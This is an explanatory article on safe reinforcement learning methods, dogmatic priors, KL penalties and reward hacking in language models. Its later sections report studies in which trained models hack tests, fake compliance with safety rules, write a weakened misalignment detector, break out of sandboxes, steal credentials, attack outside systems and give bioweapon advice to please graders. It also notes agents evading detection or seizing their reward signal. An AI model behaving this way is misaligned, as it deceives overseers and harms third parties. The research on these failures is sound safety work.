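Wendl and colleagues trained fallbacks in simulators with slightly wrong physics, then continued training under the correct physics. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, walking, and steering around hazards. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and Primal-Dual, which don't guarantee safety during learning. All four methods started from the same policy in each task.

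SOOPER's largest recorded cost stayed within the budget in every task. These costs are averages over 128 runs, so some individual runs may have exceeded the budget. In each task, SOOPER earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget. It also stayed within the budget when it controlled the pole from camera images, and when its fallback policy came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

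Another experiment tested how useful the prior policy was as a guide. A simulated robot had already learned to reach a target, which gave it the prior policy, and now had to reach a target half as wide. When the researchers trained the exploring policy from scratch, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback. It succeeded when it started from the prior policy. The robot stayed within the budget with either the prior policy or a hand-written braking routine as the fallback, but it learned more slowly with the braking routine.

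The most realistic test used a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Touching a tyre incurred a cost that rose with the car's kinetic energy. The fallback came from a simulator, and the car then learned on the real track. Over five repetitions, it ended with about twice the fallback's reward, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. In a second version, the fallback came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the budget.

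The budget limits cost over a whole episode, but Wendl and colleagues would like to guarantee with high probability that the agent avoids particular states. They also want a method for agents that learn from one continuous run without resets. SOOPER's guarantee currently assumes that each episode starts afresh, so it doesn't cover damage that carries over into later episodes. They also suggest trying harder tasks and more powerful models.

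### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Both SAILR and SOOPER require the designer to specify what counts as harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid harms nobody thought to specify, in a world without resets. The agent considers a large set of possible worlds and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It selects worlds, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

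A robot that maximises expected return would enter the gate that may be a shortcut or a trap, even with a 49% chance of a trap. At those odds, a pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 keeps both worlds. Its worst case is then 0 for the gate and 1/2 for patrolling, so it continues patrolling. If the probability of a trap were only 4%, the probability of the shortcut world alone would exceed β, and the agent would enter the gate.

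Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent, like Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one possible world and one hypothesis about the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs. It calculates what the mentor would earn in that world and asks the mentor to act if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose the agent draws the shortcut world and the hypothesis that the mentor takes the gate. The mentor would earn 1, while the agent's worst-case value is 1/2. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks with probability 1/4. It also asks whenever the worst case of every available policy is zero.

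Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent, too, eventually matches its mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

The safety guarantee concerns *unprecedented events*. Let E be any event that has not yet happened, such as a wheel touching the seedlings. With probability at least

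1 − (1 − β) / (c w),

the agent never causes E for the first time during its whole life, though the mentor may. Here w is the prior probability of the real world. The proof imagines a twin of that world, which is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The number c is the twin's prior probability divided by w.

Until E happens, the agent cannot tell the twin from the real world, so the twin keeps its share of the probability. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the worlds the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The designer doesn't need to think of the seedlings in advance, because a twin exists for every event that is simple enough to compute.

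The same kind of construction was a weakness of the ordinary Bayesian imitator, which gave some probability to a courier who would change her behaviour after the first snowfall. Here it provides the protection, because when snow first falls, one of the twins predicts zero reward whatever the agent does, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore asks the mentor.

This protection requires β to be very close to 1. If w is 1/2 and c is 1/1,024, keeping the probability of failure below 1% requires β to be within about five millionths of 1. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, β must be within about 10⁻³⁵ of 1. A very high β also makes the agent avoid harmless novelties or ask about them. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the probability assigned to the real world rises before the agent takes over. The guarantee stops covering an event once it has happened, so if the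 mentor drives through the seedlings once, the agent is no longer protected against doing the same.

The proofs assume that the real world and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities the agent considers, and that observed rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The results on performance hold only in the limit, so they cannot be used to predict how many requests the mentor will receive. The calculation is intractable for any rich set of worlds. Cohen and Hutter hoped that approximations would keep the useful properties, but offered no practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

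The three methods make different demands:

| | SAILR | SOOPER | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes over | Backup policy | Cautious policy prior | Person or known-safe policy |
| When | An action adds too much risk | Cost so far plus pessimistic future cost reaches the budget | The mentor might do much better, or every worst case is zero |
| What the designer must specify | Unsafe states | Cost function and budget | Possible worlds and degree of pessimism |
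| Evidence | Proofs and simulated robots | Proofs, simulated robots and a race car | Proofs |

### What would carry over to language-model agents

SOOPER's check follows the principle that every action should leave a way to retreat without exceeding the safety limit. This principle also makes sense for an agent that edits files or sends messages, but the theorems do not carry over directly because they concern physical movement with normally distributed disturbances.

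The first problem is finding a safe fallback. A language-model agent can stop, hand over to a person or restore a saved copy of the system, but none of these is always safe. Stopping halfway through converting a company's database may leave the data unusable, and restoring a saved copy won't unsend an email. The agent would therefore need to know whether an action can be undone before taking it.

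The cost function is harder to provide. The race car's cost depends on its position and speed, which sensors can measure. Whether an agent has exceeded its authority depends on permissions and intentions that may not be written down. A second model could estimate the cost, but the agent could exploit that model's mistakes.

The reward for a takeover also affects how strongly training encourages the agent to exploit these loopholes. Suppose the agent earns 1 for finishing a task alone and 0.6 for handing it to a person. If every detected violation ends the episode with a reward of −1, as a takeover does in SAILR, the agent gains 2 points by evading detection. If it instead receives what the person would have earned, as in SOOPER, it still gains 0.4.

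SOOPER also needs a model that predicts what an action will do and how uncertain the prediction is. Adding a token to a text has a predictable result, but running a command on someone else's server may not. A language model can output a probability that a command is safe, but a safety check based on that probability is only as accurate as the probability itself. Developers would have few examples of rare, serious harms to test it against.

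An agent can ask a mentor for help without a cost function, and people can already approve an agent's actions one at a time, but the number of requests is a problem. If an agent takes 500 actions per training attempt and asks the mentor about 1% of them, a person must answer five requests per attempt, or 5 million over a million attempts. Developers could use another model as the mentor for most of these requests, but Cohen and Hutter's guarantee would then protect only against events that this model would not cause itself.

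## What becomes of a prior as training goes on

A belief, a standing penalty and a starting point can each make the delivery robot take the longer route on its first day, but their effects diverge as training continues.

### Beliefs that no evidence reaches

Data corrects a wrong belief only if the agent does something that produces the data. The gate from the courtyard, for example, may lead to a shortcut that gives a reward of 1 per step or a trap that gives 0 forever, while patrolling gives 1/2. A robot that assigns the trap a probability of 49% takes the gate and immediately finds out which it is.

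A robot that gives the trap a probability of 51% keeps patrolling. Both of its hypotheses about the gate predict the reward of 1/2 that it earns by patrolling, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 51% even after a million steps.

The outcome would be different if the robot could recover from a bad choice. Suppose the trap holds it for one step without reward and it can then go back to patrolling. On a scale where earning 1 per step forever is worth 1, patrolling is worth 0.5 and taking the gate is worth (1 − p) + 0.5γp, where p is the probability of the trap. The gate is better whenever p is below 1/(2 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a far-sighted robot takes the gate unless it is more than 99% sure of a trap.

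Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a prior can keep an agent from gathering the evidence that would correct it. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent with a prior over all computable environments. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of actions it never takes. Leike and Hutter used this gap to construct a *dogmatic prior*, which can keep AIXI following any computable policy, however pointless.

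Suppose a robot's policy is to drive in circles. The construction starts from an ordinary prior ξ over all computable worlds and adds extra weight to one special world. The special world gets weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ gets ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. While the robot drives in circles, the special world behaves exactly as ξ predicts. Once the robot does anything else, every reward in the special world is 0 from then on. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so leaving the circle is worth at most ε/(1 + ε).

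With ε = 0.01, the special world has a weight of about 99%, and leaving the circle is worth less than 0.01. The robot therefore keeps circling as long as it expects circling to earn more than 1% of the maximum. Each further lap is as probable under the special world as under the ordinary prior, so that weight never falls. This happens even though the new prior still gives every computable world some probability.

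A system that only predicts does not get stuck in this way. Leike and Hutter point out that Solomonoff induction makes a limited number of errors on a computable sequence, and that changing the programming language shifts this limit only by a constant. A predictor sees the next item in the sequence whatever it predicted, whereas an agent's choices determine which data it gets.

The theorem shows that a prior can include every possibility and still prevent learning. It does not show that ordinary priors behave like the dogmatic prior, which nobody would choose on purpose. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to sets of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture. For agents with a fixed, finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also found a prior under which all policies are equally good, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

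They suggest extra exploration or optimism as a remedy, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one option. But exploration that overcomes the dogma also removes the protection it gave. If the robot assigns the trap a probability of 51%, posterior sampling draws the world with the shortcut 49% of the time. The robot almost certainly takes the gate within ten draws, and by its own estimate it then has a 51% chance of never coming back. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is safe because it considers worlds much like the special one, in which an unprecedented event leads to zero reward forever. Its mentor can supply the missing evidence by acting first, although the mentor then takes the risk.

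### Penalties that keep their strength

Under a KL penalty, the base policy's influence does not shrink as evidence accumulates. In the coding example, a penalty with β = 0.5 held the hack to 0.7% of attempts, and it would limit a real improvement equally. If the base policy produces a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, and a correct proof earns 1 point more, the best penalised policy produces one only 0.7% of the time, however long training lasts. Raising this to 90% requires lowering β to about 0.11, and an equally rare and equally rewarding hack could then become just as common.

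A developer who trusts the reward more than the base policy therefore has a reason to drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops it. The paper explains that training from human feedback aims to align a model without moving it far from its starting point, but a model learning to reason at length can move a long way, so the penalty is unnecessary. *DAPO* also replaces the reward model, which a policy can hack, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The training problems were mathematics questions with whole-number answers, so there was less to exploit than in a set of software tests.

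Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO and 47% for a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base. However, the paper breaks down this gain by adding five other changes one at a time, and does not test removing the penalty separately. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing it, while *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) keeps a divergence term to limit diversity collapse. In the SAGE experiments, keeping the usual penalty gave slightly better test scores than dropping it, so it is still unclear whether removing the penalty helps.

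DAPO does limit individual updates by no longer pushing a token's probability higher once it has grown by 28% since the model last sampled answers. A token can still go from 1% to 90% in 19 rounds of sampling, because the limit applies only to the change from the previous round's policy. The limit is like a penalty for moving away from a base policy that is reset every round.

### Staying near the start without a penalty

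Without a KL penalty, the original model is only a starting point, but reinforcement learning may still stay fairly close to it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples, with GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated tasks to see what they had forgotten. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO had kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by imitation had lost a good deal of theirs.

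The explanation is that many policies can solve a task equally well, and GRPO trains on the model's own samples. Shenfeld and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, where any even digit counted as correct for an even one. Suppose it sees a 4:

| Answer | Base model | After rewarding every even answer | After imitating labels that all say 8 |
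|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Odd digits | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D(learned‖base) in nats | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

Both trained policies are always correct. The one trained with rewards keeps the base model's correct answers in their original proportions, which makes it the perfect policy closest to the base model in KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and certain regularity conditions hold, policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect policy that the model can represent.

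They also found that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. The best predictor was D(base‖learned), which explained 96% of the variation in the digit experiment. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The training method mattered less, since imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the digit labels to keep the KL divergence as small as possible. In a comparison of four training methods, the difference in forgetting came from learning from the model's own samples rather than from learning from wrong answers.

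This can be true alongside the claim in DAPO that reasoning models move far from their starting point. The closest policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the base model, where p is the base model's chance of success. That is 0.1 nats for a task the base model already solves 90% of the time and 6.9 nats for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Reinforcement learning avoids unnecessary movement, but there is no limit on how far the reward can move the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they do not know why a larger KL divergence on one task disrupts others.

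This kind of closeness only partly protects against reward hacking. Suppose a model solves a coding task honestly in 10% of attempts and passes by editing the tests in 0.1%. The closest perfect policy solves it honestly about 99% of the time and hacks about 1% of the time. But if the task is impossible, only hacks pass, so the closest perfect policy hacks every time.

### Whether good dispositions survive rewarded hacking

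Developers often train a language model to be honest and considerate before or while training it on tasks that a program grades. If some of those tasks reward cheating, the model might learn only a few tricks, or its behaviour might change more widely. Researchers have obtained conflicting results on which of these happens.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) reports a broad change in a model's behavior. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals and pretend to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced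 a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Later training from human feedback made it behave well in chat but not in programming.

The wording of the training prompt also mattered. The Decoder reports that strict warnings against hacking led to more misalignment, while prompts that explicitly allowed it led to much less. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to hack does not learn to associate hacking with deception and sabotage. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, can limit what else the model learns from hacking, but it does not remove the hack itself.

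Outsiders could not check this directly, because they had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore rebuilt the procedure at the UK's AI Security Institute. They reproduced two versions, one that told the model about hacks in the prompt and one that first fine-tuned it on synthetic documents. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* used reinforcement learning alone and found a much narrower effect, in which the model learned context-dependent hacks and sometimes found new ones but did not become more broadly misaligned. A comment on that work quotes OpenAI's researchers as finding no sign of a misaligned persona in one of their models that took misaligned actions. What a model reads about hacking before training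 may therefore affect what it learns when hacking is rewarded.

In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues published Anthropic's larger follow-up, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it found notes from a previous agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked Hugging Face anyway, after confirming that the site appeared real. Before the hacking training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack.

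Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no misconduct would earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence of research sabotage, self-preservation or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode, whereas the model in the 2025 study sabotaged safety research. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a deployed agent may treat a test suite or a performance target as a grader, and Hacker-Opus gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader.

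The good behaviour elsewhere could also mean either that the original disposition survived or that the model had nothing to gain from behaving badly. Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary behavioural tests barely show that Hacker-Opus is misaligned. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* raises the related worry that alignment training might teach such a model what graders want without changing its values. A model that behaves well to please a grader might not behave well when it sees no grader.

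The experiment used a high concentration of hackable tasks. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month to review them and found problems in more than 10%, including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Qi and colleagues still consider their set-up a plausible proxy for a training run whose developers made no serious effort to prevent hacking.

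*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) concludes that character training does not prevent reward hacking. The researchers put the open model gpt-oss-20b through three stages of character training, then trained it on hackable coding tasks. They also tried mixing training on a written constitution into the coding stage. The tests included programming problems whose checks contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by writing code for the particular test cases.

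OpenAI obtained a more encouraging result under gentler conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and business. With the same compute, the resulting model outperformed one trained on the ordinary mix in 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment and benefit. Thirty of these improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on three evaluations.

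The improvement carried over between subjects. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the score for avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The reward mattered more than the subject, because the same multi-domain conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant gains. The trained model also refused more requests, 2.7% instead of 1.5% in everyday chat, but it still did better on the questions that both models answered.

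To test whether the good behaviour would last, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell:

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
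| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the second model. The comparison does not show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because the first model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might make behaviour harder to change.

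This result does not contradict *It's Just a Small Weapon*, because OpenAI kept rewarding good behaviour throughout training and did not deliberately fill the other 95% with hackable tasks. Its fine-tuning test taught the model to give bad advice, which is different from letting a model discover that cheating earns more reward. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) may offer more relevant evidence. It trained models on documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that this worked better than demonstrations alone and that some of the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

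### If reward does most of the teaching

In all these studies, the model had learned a great deal from human text before reinforcement learning began. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects the most capable future agents to learn mainly from reward, as the programs that mastered Go did. He considers the human brain the only known general intelligence and, in a broad sense, a reinforcement learner. He argues that a person can learn to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and 5 billion dollars.

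The reward function, a small piece of code, would largely determine what such agents become. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Swapping the two numbers would produce an expert at losing. He argues that a powerful agent with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody knows what the right one is. For instance, punishing an agent for misbehaving in practice means punishing it for getting caught.

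Byrnes proposes studying how the brain's own rewards, such as pain and the pleasure of eating, sometimes lead to compassion and respect for norms. When a reader asked why neuroscientists think the brain uses reinforcement learning at all, Byrnes replied that neuroscientists disagree about this, largely because they define the term differently. He said the brain has a system that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but it does not run the algorithms that AI researchers currently publish as reinforcement learning.

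Another reader asked how this relates to inferring rewards from people, as in inverse reinforcement learning and CIRL. Byrnes welcomed a variety of approaches but doubted that these would solve the problems he worries about. An agent that builds its own model of the world has no label showing which part of the model represents a person or what that person wants. The agent might also seize control of its reward signal. Or, like Carey's robot with the wrong prior, it might stop deferring to people once it believes it has learned all it can from them. Byrnes also suspects that algorithms compatible with this kind of inference would be much less powerful than the ones he expects.

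A third exchange concerned Murray Shanahan's claim in a 2015 book that a suitable reward function would guarantee a benevolent AI. Byrnes objected that this confuses the reward function with the agent's goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Even a correct reward function can therefore teach the wrong goal if the training situations do not distinguish that goal from the intended one.

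Byrnes's forecast is uncertain, and so is how far his warning applies to agents that combine pretraining with reinforcement learning. AlphaZero started from random play, so it had no earlier behaviour for the reward to overwrite. Hacker-Opus did have earlier behaviour, and training in 80 hackable environments changed how it acted around graders without visibly changing how it acted elsewhere. An agent that learned almost everything from reward would have much less behaviour from other sources to rely on where the reward was wrong.
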